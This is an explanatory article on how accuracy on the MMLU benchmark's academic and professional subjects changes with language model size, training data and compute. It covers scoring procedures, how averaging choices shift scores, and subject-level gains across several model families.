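# How Accuracy on Academic and Professional Subjects Changes with Model Size

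## How the tests are built and scored, and what model size means

A language model is a computer program that predicts what is likely to come next in a text. Companies train these programs on trillions of words, and since about 2020 they have compared them partly by their accuracy on thousands of multiple-choice questions about school, university and professional subjects, from chemistry to accounting to law. Larger models generally get more of these questions right, but the improvement varies by subject. In some subjects accuracy rose early, while in professional law and one of the moral subjects even fairly large models for a long time did little better than guessing. Researchers have asked why subjects differ so much, whether a model that improves overall also gains narrow knowledge, and how well anyone can forecast the score in a single subject. The answers depend on how people put the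 exams together and what they mean by a "larger" model.

### Where the questions come from

The standard exam is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, after models had matched people on the leading language tests within about a year of each test's release. MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, each with one correct answer. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources: practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination (an entrance test for US graduate schools), university course questions, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some fields appear at several levels. Psychology, for instance, has a high-school subject in the style of Advanced Placement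 exams and a professional subject with practice questions for the psychologists' licensing exam. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the subjects into humanities, social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "other", which includes medicine and accounting.

MMLU includes five questions per subject as worked examples and another 1,540 for adjusting the test procedure. The rest form the test set, which has 14,042 questions in its released version. A few question texts appear more than once, so only 13,937 are distinct, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page.

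In one professional law question, an encyclopedia salesman reads a sign on a recluse's land that bars salesmen and warns trespassers that they proceed at their own risk. He drives up to the house anyway, and an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. Can he recover damages? Each option pairs a verdict with a reason. One is that he cannot, because he ignored the sign. Another is that he cannot, if the owner reasonably feared that intruders would harm him or his family. A third is that he can, unless the owner meant only to deter people and not to hurt them. Knowing the general rule on booby traps isn't enough, since two options can share a verdict and differ only in the legal ground.

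Law questions are also long. The average professional law prompt is about 8,100 characters, including example questions, compared with about 1,300 for abstract algebra, according to the *MMLU* documentation for EvalScope, a software package for testing models.

### From probabilities to a score

A model takes MMLU without any special preparation. The prompt has a line naming the subject, then five worked examples with their answers, then the real question and the word "Answer:". The examples mainly show the format.

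Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "Answer:", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. The model can therefore earn the point even if it gave an unrelated word a higher probability than any of the letters.

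Other testers have used different procedures to determine a model's answer, and the choice can change its score considerably. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and ran a public leaderboard, compared three procedures in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The original procedure is the one just described. HELM, Stanford's testing software, gives credit only if the model writes the right letter. The Evaluation Harness, a package from the non-profit EleutherAI, at that time compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including both letter and wording. LLaMA 65B, a 2023 Meta model, scored 63.6% under the original procedure, 63.7% under HELM and 48.8% under the Harness. The ranking also changed, with Falcon 40B almost 8 points behind LLaMA 65B under the original procedure but about 4 points ahead under the Harness. EleutherAI's contributors have since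 changed the Harness to match the original.

The letter-writing procedure became common partly because many commercial services do not disclose token probabilities. Mai and Liang run the MMLU tests at Stanford and describe them in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. They used the procedure to test 25 models and got scores up to 5 points away from those the developers had published. Anthropic's Claude 3 kept replying in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

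In all these procedures the model picks an option immediately, which is called direct answering. In step-by-step answering, it writes out some reasoning first. A difference between a small and a large model's scores is informative only if the same procedure produced both. Mai and Liang point to Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra, which compared the model's 90.04% score from an elaborate step-by-step procedure with a rival's score from the ordinary five-example procedure. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% under the ordinary procedure.

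### Guessing, crowd workers and experts

On questions with four options, guessing gets 25% right on average. This chance level is the effective minimum score, so a score of 30% reflects very little knowledge, and learning can raise a model's score by at most 75 points above chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues also give human scores for comparison. People without special training, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks), got 34.5%. For experts, they estimate 89.8%, but no group of experts answered the questions to produce that number. Instead, they took the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile (better than 95 of every 100 candidates) on the exams behind MMLU, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they could find no such figure, they made an educated guess. A single person would be unlikely to reach 89.8%, because it assumes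 a top candidate's score on every exam.

Models have since reached that mark. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%, and the leading models' scores are now so high and so close together that MMLU is hardly useful for telling them apart.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions in 14 broad subject groups. They raised the number of options from four to ten for most questions, which lowers the score expected from random guessing to a little over 10%.

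### Pooling questions or averaging subjects

The number of test questions in MMLU varies greatly by subject. Professional law has 1,534, and moral scenarios, in which the model judges whether everyday actions are clearly wrong, has 895. Ten subjects have 100, and Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a median of 173 in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*.

A tester can turn this into one number by pooling, which means counting the share of all 14,042 questions the model got right. Or the tester can work out the accuracy in each subject separately and take the plain average of the 57 results, so that a subject with 100 questions counts as much as one with 1,534. Programmers call pooling "micro-averaging" and the per-subject version "macro-averaging". The weights come out very differently:

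| | Test questions | Weight when pooled | Weight when subjects are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| All 19 STEM subjects | 3,153 | 22.5% | 33.3% |

Suppose a model gets 50% in professional law, 50% in moral scenarios and 90% in each of the other 55 subjects. Its per-subject average is (2 × 50 + 55 × 90) / 57, or 88.6%. Its pooled score is 83.1%, because the two weak subjects contain more than a sixth of the questions. A second model that gets 88% in every subject scores 88% by either method, which is slightly lower than the first model's per-subject average but almost 5 points higher than its pooled score.

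If the first model's law accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, its pooled score goes up by 2.2 points and its per-subject average by about 0.4. A late jump in law or moral scenarios can therefore look like general improvement in the pooled score while barely changing the per-subject average. The pooled humanities score is even more sensitive to these two subjects, which supply just over half of its questions.

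Both conventions are in use, and reports of MMLU scores don't always mention which one applies. Hendrycks and colleagues pooled the questions from all subjects, while Meta publishes averages over subjects for its Llama models. The LM Evaluation Harness manual, *Groups & Benchmarks*, specifies pooling for MMLU. Hugging Face's leaderboard ran on the Harness but took the plain average over subjects, as a staff member confirmed in thomwolf's *MMLU blog post discussion*.

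Pooling also gives science and mathematics less weight in the total, because they make up a third of the subjects but less than a quarter of the questions. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 questions. Rankings by total score followed accuracy outside STEM more closely than accuracy within it. Choosing the top 50 models by total score for work that needs heavy reasoning would miss roughly 22% of the top 50 in a STEM ranking. Paquin and Jain conclude that the total mainly measures factual recall. Whether or not they are right, the question counts alone probably account for some of the tilt away from STEM.

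Scores are also noisier in subjects with few questions. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 50%, its score on 100 questions will typically be off by about 5 points by chance. On professional law's 1,534 questions, the typical error is about 1.3 points. A 4-point gain between two model sizes is therefore decent evidence of progress in law but weak evidence in abstract algebra, which has only 100 questions. Averages across subjects give both gains the same weight.

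### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

"Model size" usually means the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Developers often put the count in the name, as in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. People sometimes call a model "larger" when they mean that it was trained with more tokens or more compute, both of which tend to grow with the parameter count. The number of training tokens measures how much text developers run through the model, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to do so.

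Parameters, training tokens and compute are linked by a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Few developers are this open. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, says in its *Estimation* guide that it often has to estimate compute because papers do not report it plainly.

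During this training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in real text. Loss measures how bad these predictions are. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 10% gives 2.30, and complete certainty in the right token gives zero. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all tokens. This objective doesn't specifically target subjects such as law or chemistry, but a model gets better at MMLU subjects because knowing about them helps it predict text about them. A small drop in average loss can accompany a large gain in one subject and almost none in another.

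Researchers isolate the effect of size with a size ladder, a set of models of different sizes that share the same or similar training. *Pythia* (2023) is an especially well-controlled ladder because its models span several orders of magnitude in size and have the same architecture and the same training data in the same order. Llama 3.1 is a ladder of three models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on about 15 trillion tokens according to Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*. These models date from 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them, but they are useful here because Meta published their sizes, training data and scores side by side. Since all three trained on about the same number of tokens, compute rises roughly in proportion to parameters, about fifty-fold from the smallest to the largest, so the ladder cannot separate the effect of parameters from the effect of compute.

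Then there is the question of which version of a model to test. Next-token training (developers call it pre-training) produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human preferences between responses, and the result is an instruction-tuned model. This later training adds no parameters but does change the score. On MMLU with five examples and per-subject averaging, Meta reports:

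| Llama 3.1 | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| 70 billion parameters | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| 405 billion parameters | 85.2% | 87.3% |

Accuracy rises 18.5 points with size among the base models. Instruction tuning adds 2 to 4 points at each size, which is about as large as many of the gaps between subjects or neighbouring model sizes. Comparing a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one overstates the effect of size, because some of the difference comes from instruction tuning.

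## Parameters, training data and compute: which of them raised the average score

Parameters and compute rose together across the Llama 3.1 models, which makes their effects hard to separate. This problem is general because compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so changing one of the three quantities changes at least one of the others. Researchers can still hold one constant, and DeepMind did this in two ways. In 2021 it published a family of models that differed greatly in size but were trained on the same number of tokens. In 2022 it trained a new model with the same compute as the largest of that family, but with a quarter of the parameters and far more text.

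A fourth cause is training method, which here means the developer's other choices: the mix of text, the network's design, and any further training after the model has learned to predict text.

### GPT-3 and UnifiedQA

Hendrycks and colleagues first compared MMLU scores across model sizes in 2020, using the four GPT-3 variants that OpenAI offered. They give the sizes as 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. With five worked examples, the variants scored 25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9%, respectively. Accuracy barely changed as the parameter count grew nearly fivefold from 2.7 to 13 billion, then rose 18 points with the next thirteenfold increase.

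There was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise in MMLU scores between those sizes could have been gradual rather than sudden. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the small GPT-3 models were already well above guessing and improved more smoothly with size. MMLU may have been too hard to measure what the small models had learned.

The largest GPT-3 did best in the social sciences (50.4%) and worst in STEM (36.7%), with the humanities at 40.8%. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were STEM subjects heavy on mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the model learned facts more easily than procedures. GPT-3 could complete a sentence listing the order of operations in arithmetic, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

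UnifiedQA showed that a smaller model could outscore a much larger one. Its developers made it by further training T5, a Google language model, on existing collections of questions and answers. With 11 billion parameters, it scored 48.9% on MMLU, 5 points more than the largest GPT-3, which was sixteen times its size, and 23 points more than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. It beat the largest GPT-3 in all four broad fields, by between 3.5 and 6.2 points.

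It is hard to say how much of this came from practice on questions, because T5 and GPT-3 differ in design and training text, and their scoring differed too. For UnifiedQA, Hendrycks and colleagues took as its answer the option that shared the most words with the model's written output. Practice alone was not enough, since the smallest UnifiedQA, with 60 million parameters, reached only 29.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained three older models on the same question collections plus MMLU's own practice questions, and these scored between 27% and 32%. They concluded that size is a key component and that further training also helps, which seems about right.

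### Larger models, same text

DeepMind's 2021 models allow a much cleaner comparison. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, the largest named Gopher. All six were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mix of web pages, books, news and code, so the amount of text cannot explain any difference between them. Gopher had about 40 times the parameters of the next largest model, which had 7.1 billion, and so took about 40 times the compute to train.

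Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU. The 7.1-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 29.5%, and two smaller ones scored 27.3% and 25.7%. Gopher beat every smaller model in the family in 55 of the 57 subjects.

Rae and colleagues published all the subject scores, which makes it possible to average them within Hendrycks and colleagues' four broad fields:

| Field (number of subjects) | 7.1 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters | Gain in points |
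|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences (12) | 31.0% | 71.2% | 40.1 |
| Humanities (13) | 28.0% | 65.8% | 37.8 |
| Other, including medicine and business (13) | 31.0% | 64.0% | 33.1 |
| STEM (19) | 30.1% | 48.0% | 17.9 |

(These are plain averages over subjects. The published 60.0% is probably a pooled score, since the plain average of all 57 subjects comes to 60.6%.)

Among the STEM subjects, the average score on the five in mathematics and statistics rose by only 4 points, from 29.9% to 33.9%, while the average on the other 14 rose by 23 points. The college biology score rose from 27.1% to 70.8%. In high school mathematics, the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 23.0% and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 23.7%, both slightly worse than guessing.

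Gopher failed to beat its smaller relatives in only two subjects, high school mathematics and abstract algebra. Rae and colleagues remark that scale appeared to hurt there. I think that reads too much into the numbers, because all the models were guessing. The abstract algebra score fell from 28% to 25% on 100 questions, where chance alone typically moves a score by about 4 points.

The same pattern held beyond MMLU. Rae and colleagues ran 152 tests, including the 57 MMLU subjects, and compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models on each. Medicine, science, technology, social science and the humanities gained the most. Mathematics, logic and common sense gained the least, though the small gain in common sense was largely because the smaller models were already fairly good at it. Rae and colleagues judged that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical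 and logical reasoning. Later models answer school mathematics well, but their developers had changed much more than scale, including the training text and the use of step-by-step answering.

Comparing Gopher with GPT-3 gives a rough idea of how much choices other than parameter count and number of training tokens matter. Both models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and Gopher had 1.6 times the parameters, yet it scored 16 points higher. Between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, the Gopher family gained about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, 1.6 times the parameters would add about 4 points. Scores may well have risen faster near the top of that range, but they would have to have risen about four times as fast to explain the whole gap. Rae and colleagues credit their dataset as well as scale; books made up 27% of Gopher's training text and about 16% of GPT-3's. Gopher's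 prompt, which introduced the answerer as a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI, could also explain part of the gap.

Rae and colleagues plotted the Gopher models' loss against parameters, with both axes logarithmic. The models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line, but the loss of Gopher itself was noticeably off it. They suggested that either the trend bends at that size or Gopher had not had enough training.

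### Same compute, divided differently

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to split it between parameters and training tokens. The prevailing advice, from a 2020 analysis by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, was that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed it, so parameter counts went from 175 billion to 530 billion while training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

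Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 relatively small models to find how best to divide compute between model size and training data. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine amounts of compute and trained models of various sizes with each. Mid-sized models reached the lowest loss, because very small models could not capture enough and very large ones used up the compute before they had learned much. The best model size and the best number of training tokens both grew roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

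Another of the analyses fits a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by too little training. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the models' losses. For a fixed amount of compute, reducing the parameter count N makes the second term larger but allows training on more tokens, which makes the third term smaller. Gopher used much of its compute to shrink the second term and left the third one large.

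Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier advice mainly to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the parameters and which developers lower as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, whatever its length. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so the short runs did worse than they would have with shorter schedules.

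From their analyses, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. This was a long extrapolation, since Gopher's budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, so they trained a model to test the estimate. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many.

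Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. It scored above 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law, and Hoffmann and colleagues knew of no earlier model that had done so in any subject. Its average score also exceeded a 2021 forecast, in which 73 competitive forecasters had on average expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023.

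The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a newer training algorithm, a slightly different mix of text, and a revised way of cutting text into tokens that helped with mathematics and chemistry. Its larger training set was also more likely to contain exam questions. And there were only two large runs, with nothing in between. But Chinchilla beat Gopher by similar margins on other collections of tests, and the loss analysis had predicted the improvement in advance, so I think, as Hoffmann and colleagues do, that most of the gain came from the different split of compute between parameters and training data.

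Anyone who ranks models by parameter count now gets the order wrong. Adding a newer small model makes this plainer:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
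| Llama 3.1 8B, base (2024) | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.7% |

The compute column uses the six-operations rule. The last three models are close in compute, and their parameter counts run from 280 billion down to 8 billion. Llama 3.1 8B almost ties with Chinchilla and beats Gopher by more than 6 points with one thirty-fifth of the parameters. (Meta averages over subjects, which probably flatters its score slightly.)

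The larger Llama 3.1 models scored higher than the smaller ones after training on the same number of tokens, so parameter count still matters. The number of parameters limits how much a model can store, but the score also depends on how much text the developer trained the model on.

Llama 3.1 8B is far from the split between parameters and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. They would train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 205 billion tokens, and Meta used over 70 times that for a smaller one. The recommendation minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute. But a small model takes less compute each time someone uses it, so a company expecting many users has good reason to use extra compute in training.

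### Method, and how things stand in 2026

Chinchilla's gain came from a better way of using compute. Researchers call such advances in method algorithmic progress, and usually measure them by how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. Over three years, that rate would cut the compute needed 27-fold. For 2023 to 2025, the post itself estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The higher figure includes gains from post-training and applies to developers matching a capability level that others had already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

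Kaplan, whose 2020 advice Chinchilla overturned, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. In December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than three times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

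*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the limit covers later training as well as pre-training. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

Later training also weakens the link between loss and exam scores. Kaplan explains that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward a model for good answers to, say, science problems. Two models with the same pre-training loss can therefore get different MMLU scores.

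Epoch AI combines a capability index built from many tests with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from method. Such estimates can't fully separate the two, because some methods bring large gains only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The design might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 75% in a run of 10²⁵. If a company adopted the design and enlarged its runs at the same time, there would be no single right answer to how much of the gain came from compute.

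## Which subjects improve fastest, and how the answer depends on the measure

The Gopher models gained 40 points in the social sciences and 18 in STEM between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. This ranking is based on points gained by one family of models over one range of sizes. Different subjects rank first under other measures of the same scores, or between other pairs of model sizes.

### Four measures of improvement

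In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tested 15 open models on the MMLU test set and published accuracy for 56 of the 57 subjects, all but "miscellaneous". The models include several sizes each of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2. These three families date from 2024 and newer models have overtaken them, but most of their scores are far enough below the maximum to show differences between subjects. The figures below are for direct answering, where the prompt told the model to reply with exactly one letter.

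Llama's accuracy on global facts, which covers figures such as literacy rates and life expectancy, rose from 40% with 8 billion parameters to 60% with 70 billion. Its accuracy on high school government and politics rose from 78% to 96%. Global facts gained slightly more percentage points, 20 compared with 18, but the error rate fell by about four fifths in government and politics and by only a third in global facts.

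By points gained, global facts did, with 20 points against 18.

The second measure is points per tenfold increase in parameters, which is the points gained divided by the base-10 logarithm of the size ratio. Here the ratio is 70/8 = 8.75 and its logarithm is 0.94, so the gain per tenfold increase is 21.2 points for global facts and 19.1 for government. Within one ladder, this measure ranks subjects in the same order as points gained, because it divides every subject's gain by the same number. It is useful for comparing ladders that span different ranges of sizes.

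Error reduction is the percentage by which the error rate falls from the smaller model to the larger one. In global facts, the error rate fell from 60% to 40%, a reduction of 33%. In government, it fell from 22% to 4%, a reduction of 82%.

The last measure is the change in log-odds. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is negative below 50% and positive above it. Global facts rose by 0.8, from −0.41 to +0.41, and government rose by 1.9, from 1.27 to 3.18.

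So global facts is narrowly ahead on the first two measures and far behind on the other two. Eight subjects show how widely the measures can disagree (Llama, 8 to 70 billion parameters):

| Subject | Accuracy | Points gained | Points per tenfold | Error reduction | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical genetics | 63% → 94% | 31 | 32.9 | 84% | 2.22 |
| Elementary mathematics | 47% → 78% | 31 | 32.9 | 58% | 1.39 |
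| Abstract algebra | 33% → 61% | 28 | 29.7 | 42% | 1.16 |
| High school biology | 71% → 92% | 21 | 22.3 | 72% | 1.55 |
| Global facts | 40% → 60% | 20 | 21.2 | 33% | 0.81 |
| High school government | 78% → 96% | 18 | 19.1 | 82% | 1.91 |
| Professional accounting | 51% → 64% | 13 | 13.8 | 27% | 0.54 |
| High school psychology | 81% → 93% | 12 | 12.7 | 63% | 1.14 |

Among all 56 subjects, government ties for 28th by points gained but ranks second by error reduction, while abstract algebra ties for fifth by points and ranks 42nd by error reduction. A few subjects rank similarly on every measure. Moral scenarios gained the most points (35% to 88%) and is in the top three on the other measures. Professional accounting is in the lower half on every measure, and virology (49% to 52%) is last on all of them.

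The best measure depends on what someone wants to know. A student who asks a model 100 questions cares about percentage points, since a 20-point gain means 20 more right answers. Someone who has to find and fix the model's mistakes cares more about error reduction, because going from 22 mistakes in 100 to 4 removes most of the work.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test tends to follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of scale, flat near guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. A subject in the steep part therefore gains more points than one near the top, even if both are moving along their curves at the same speed. The case for log-odds is that they turn a standard S-curve running from 0% to 100% into a straight line, so equal steps represent equal progress.

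Real curves on a four-option test start at 25%, not at zero. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, correct for this by rescaling accuracy before they fit a curve:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

Q is the measured accuracy and Q_random is the accuracy of guessing, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. *Universal scaling law* (2026) applies the same correction to the log-odds, using ln((accuracy − a) / (1 − accuracy)), where a is the lowest accuracy the test allows.

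The correction multiplies every gain in points by 1.33 and leaves error reduction unchanged, so the rankings on those two measures stay the same. It changes the log-odds ranking, because abstract algebra's gain grows from 1.16 to 2.05 and government's only from 1.91 to 2.00, which puts algebra narrowly ahead.

This measure is more principled but also more sensitive to small changes in the score. Llama 8B scored 33% in abstract algebra, only 8 points above guessing, on just 100 questions. If it had answered five fewer correctly, the corrected gain would have been 3.10 instead of 2.05. For subjects that start close to chance level, the plain version is safer.

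### Three ladders, and two faulty tables

The next table gives percent accuracy with direct answering in twelve subjects, for every model in the Llama ladder and for the smallest and largest models in a Qwen and a Gemma ladder.

| Subject | Questions | Llama 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B | Qwen 3B → 32B | Gemma 2B → 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school psychology | 545 | 36 | 74 | 81 | 93 | 84 → 92 | 80 → 92 |
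| High school government | 193 | 34 | 65 | 78 | 96 | 79 → 94 | 76 → 96 |
| Marketing | 234 | 43 | 73 | 81 | 93 | 84 → 91 | 78 → 92 |
| High school biology | 310 | 37 | 56 | 71 | 92 | 81 → 93 | 68 → 91 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 36 | 63 | 63 | 94 | 74 → 91 | 68 → 83 |
| Professional psychology | 612 | 33 | 53 | 61 | 83 | 60 → 82 | 51 → 81 |
| Conceptual physics | 235 | 29 | 46 | 53 | 82 | 58 → 86 | 46 → 77 |
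| Elementary mathematics | 378 | 28 | 41 | 47 | 78 | 52 → 88 | 42 → 57 |
| Professional accounting | 282 | 27 | 44 | 51 | 64 | 49 → 65 | 39 → 57 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 22 | 34 | 40 | 56 | 44 → 66 | 33 → 44 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 61 | 41 → 61 | 36 → 44 |
| Global facts | 100 | 32 | 28 | 40 | 60 | 33 → 57 | 26 → 48 |

The table above relabels the Qwen columns because the headings in the Qwen appendix seem to be one size too large. In a separate table, Yang and colleagues report how many points step-by-step answering added in mathematics for each Qwen model: 22.3 at 1.5B, 25.8 at 3B, 27.6 at 7B, 20.0 at 14B and 13.9 at 32B. The gains calculated from the subject scores are all within 0.4 points of these, at 22.0, 25.8, 27.2, 19.9 and 13.7, but the columns they come from are headed 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and QwQ 32B (QwQ is a separate reasoning model built on Qwen).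 The table therefore treats the "7B" column as the 3B model and the "QwQ 32B" column as the ordinary 32B model. The printed Llama and Gemma headings pass the same check.

The appendix table for two other families, GLM and Phi, has a worse fault. Its scores seem to be in alphabetical order by subject, while its row labels follow a different order. In the row labelled "human sexuality", for example, step-by-step answering raises Phi's accuracy from 54% to 93%. Such a large gain would be very strange for that subject but normal for high school mathematics, which those scores would match in an alphabetical list. It's best not to use this table for single subjects.

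School-level and factual subjects improved at similar rates in the three usable model families. Global facts gained 23 points per tenfold increase in parameters for Qwen (3B to 32B), 21 for Llama (8B to 70B) and 19 for Gemma (2B to 27B). Government gained 15, 19 and 18 points respectively.

In mathematics, by contrast, the gain depended on the model family. Accuracy in elementary mathematics rose 35 points per tenfold increase in model size for Qwen and 33 for Llama, but only 13 for Gemma. Most of Gemma's shortfall comes from its two largest models. The 9B and 27B models scored 59% and 57% in elementary mathematics, 48% and 44% in high school mathematics, and 46% and 44% in abstract algebra. These small declines could easily be chance, but tripling the model's size brought no gain in mathematics, while it added 5 points in professional psychology.

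One likely reason is the training text. Krajewski and colleagues trained one set of models on a mixture of 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% worked mathematics, and another set on web pages alone. The web-only models improved with compute on general question answering, much as the others did, but stayed at chance on code and mathematics at every size. They conclude that any claim about scaling holds only for a particular mixture of training data. So how fast accuracy on mathematics improves with size depends heavily on how much mathematics the developer included in the training data, which developers often don't publish.

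### The range of sizes matters as much as the measure

Accuracy on high school psychology was 36%, 74%, 81% and 93% on the four Llama models, from smallest to largest. It rose 45 points between 1B and 8B but only 12 between 8B and 70B, although both steps multiply the number of parameters by eight or nine. Abstract algebra scores were 27%, 30%, 33% and 61%, a gain of 6 points on the first step and 28 on the second. Psychology is therefore one of the fastest-improving subjects across the three smaller models and one of the slowest between the two largest, while the reverse is true of algebra.

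In 39 of the 56 subjects, Llama gained more points between 1B and 8B than between 8B and 70B. Electrical engineering gained the same amount on both steps, and the other 16 gained more on the second. Ten of those 16 are STEM subjects, mostly mathematics, physics and computing, and two more, econometrics and formal logic, also need calculation or formal manipulation. The verbal subjects had already made much of their possible gain by 8B.

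The model size at which accuracy in a subject rises sharply also differs between model families. The 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model averaged 31% in the social sciences, barely above guessing. Llama 8B, which is about as large but was trained on far more text, averaged 67%. Most of the improvement in the social sciences therefore happened above 7 billion parameters in the Gopher family and below 8 billion in the Llama family.

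A subject can look as if size doesn't help it when the range of model sizes tested stops too early. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), accuracy on MMLU mathematics stayed at 19–20% across the Pythia models and OPT, another older family, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Over the same range, the models' loss fell by 31%, and their accuracy in simple arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%. The mathematics scores are worse than guessing, which suggests that the models systematically preferred certain wrong options. The limit came from those models rather than their size, since the 1.5B Qwen model, trained later and on different data, scored 43% in elementary mathematics.

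*Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) gives a much cleaner comparison of model sizes than any of these. It trained five models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters on the same 131 billion tokens of Romanian text in the same order, without instruction tuning. The models were tested on 1,000 four-option questions from the Romanian edition of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, and each model's answer was the option whose wording it gave the highest average probability per token. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy was 35.9%, 42.2%, 51.6%, 61.4% and 65.0%, or a gain of about 19.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

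Rotaru then fitted a separate line to each of the quiz's twelve topics. All twelve rose with size, at quite different rates:

| Topic | Points per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| History | 25.7 |
| Geography | 22.3 |
| Sport | 21.7 |
| Cinema | 21.6 |
| Religion | 20.2 |
| Science and technology | 13.1 |

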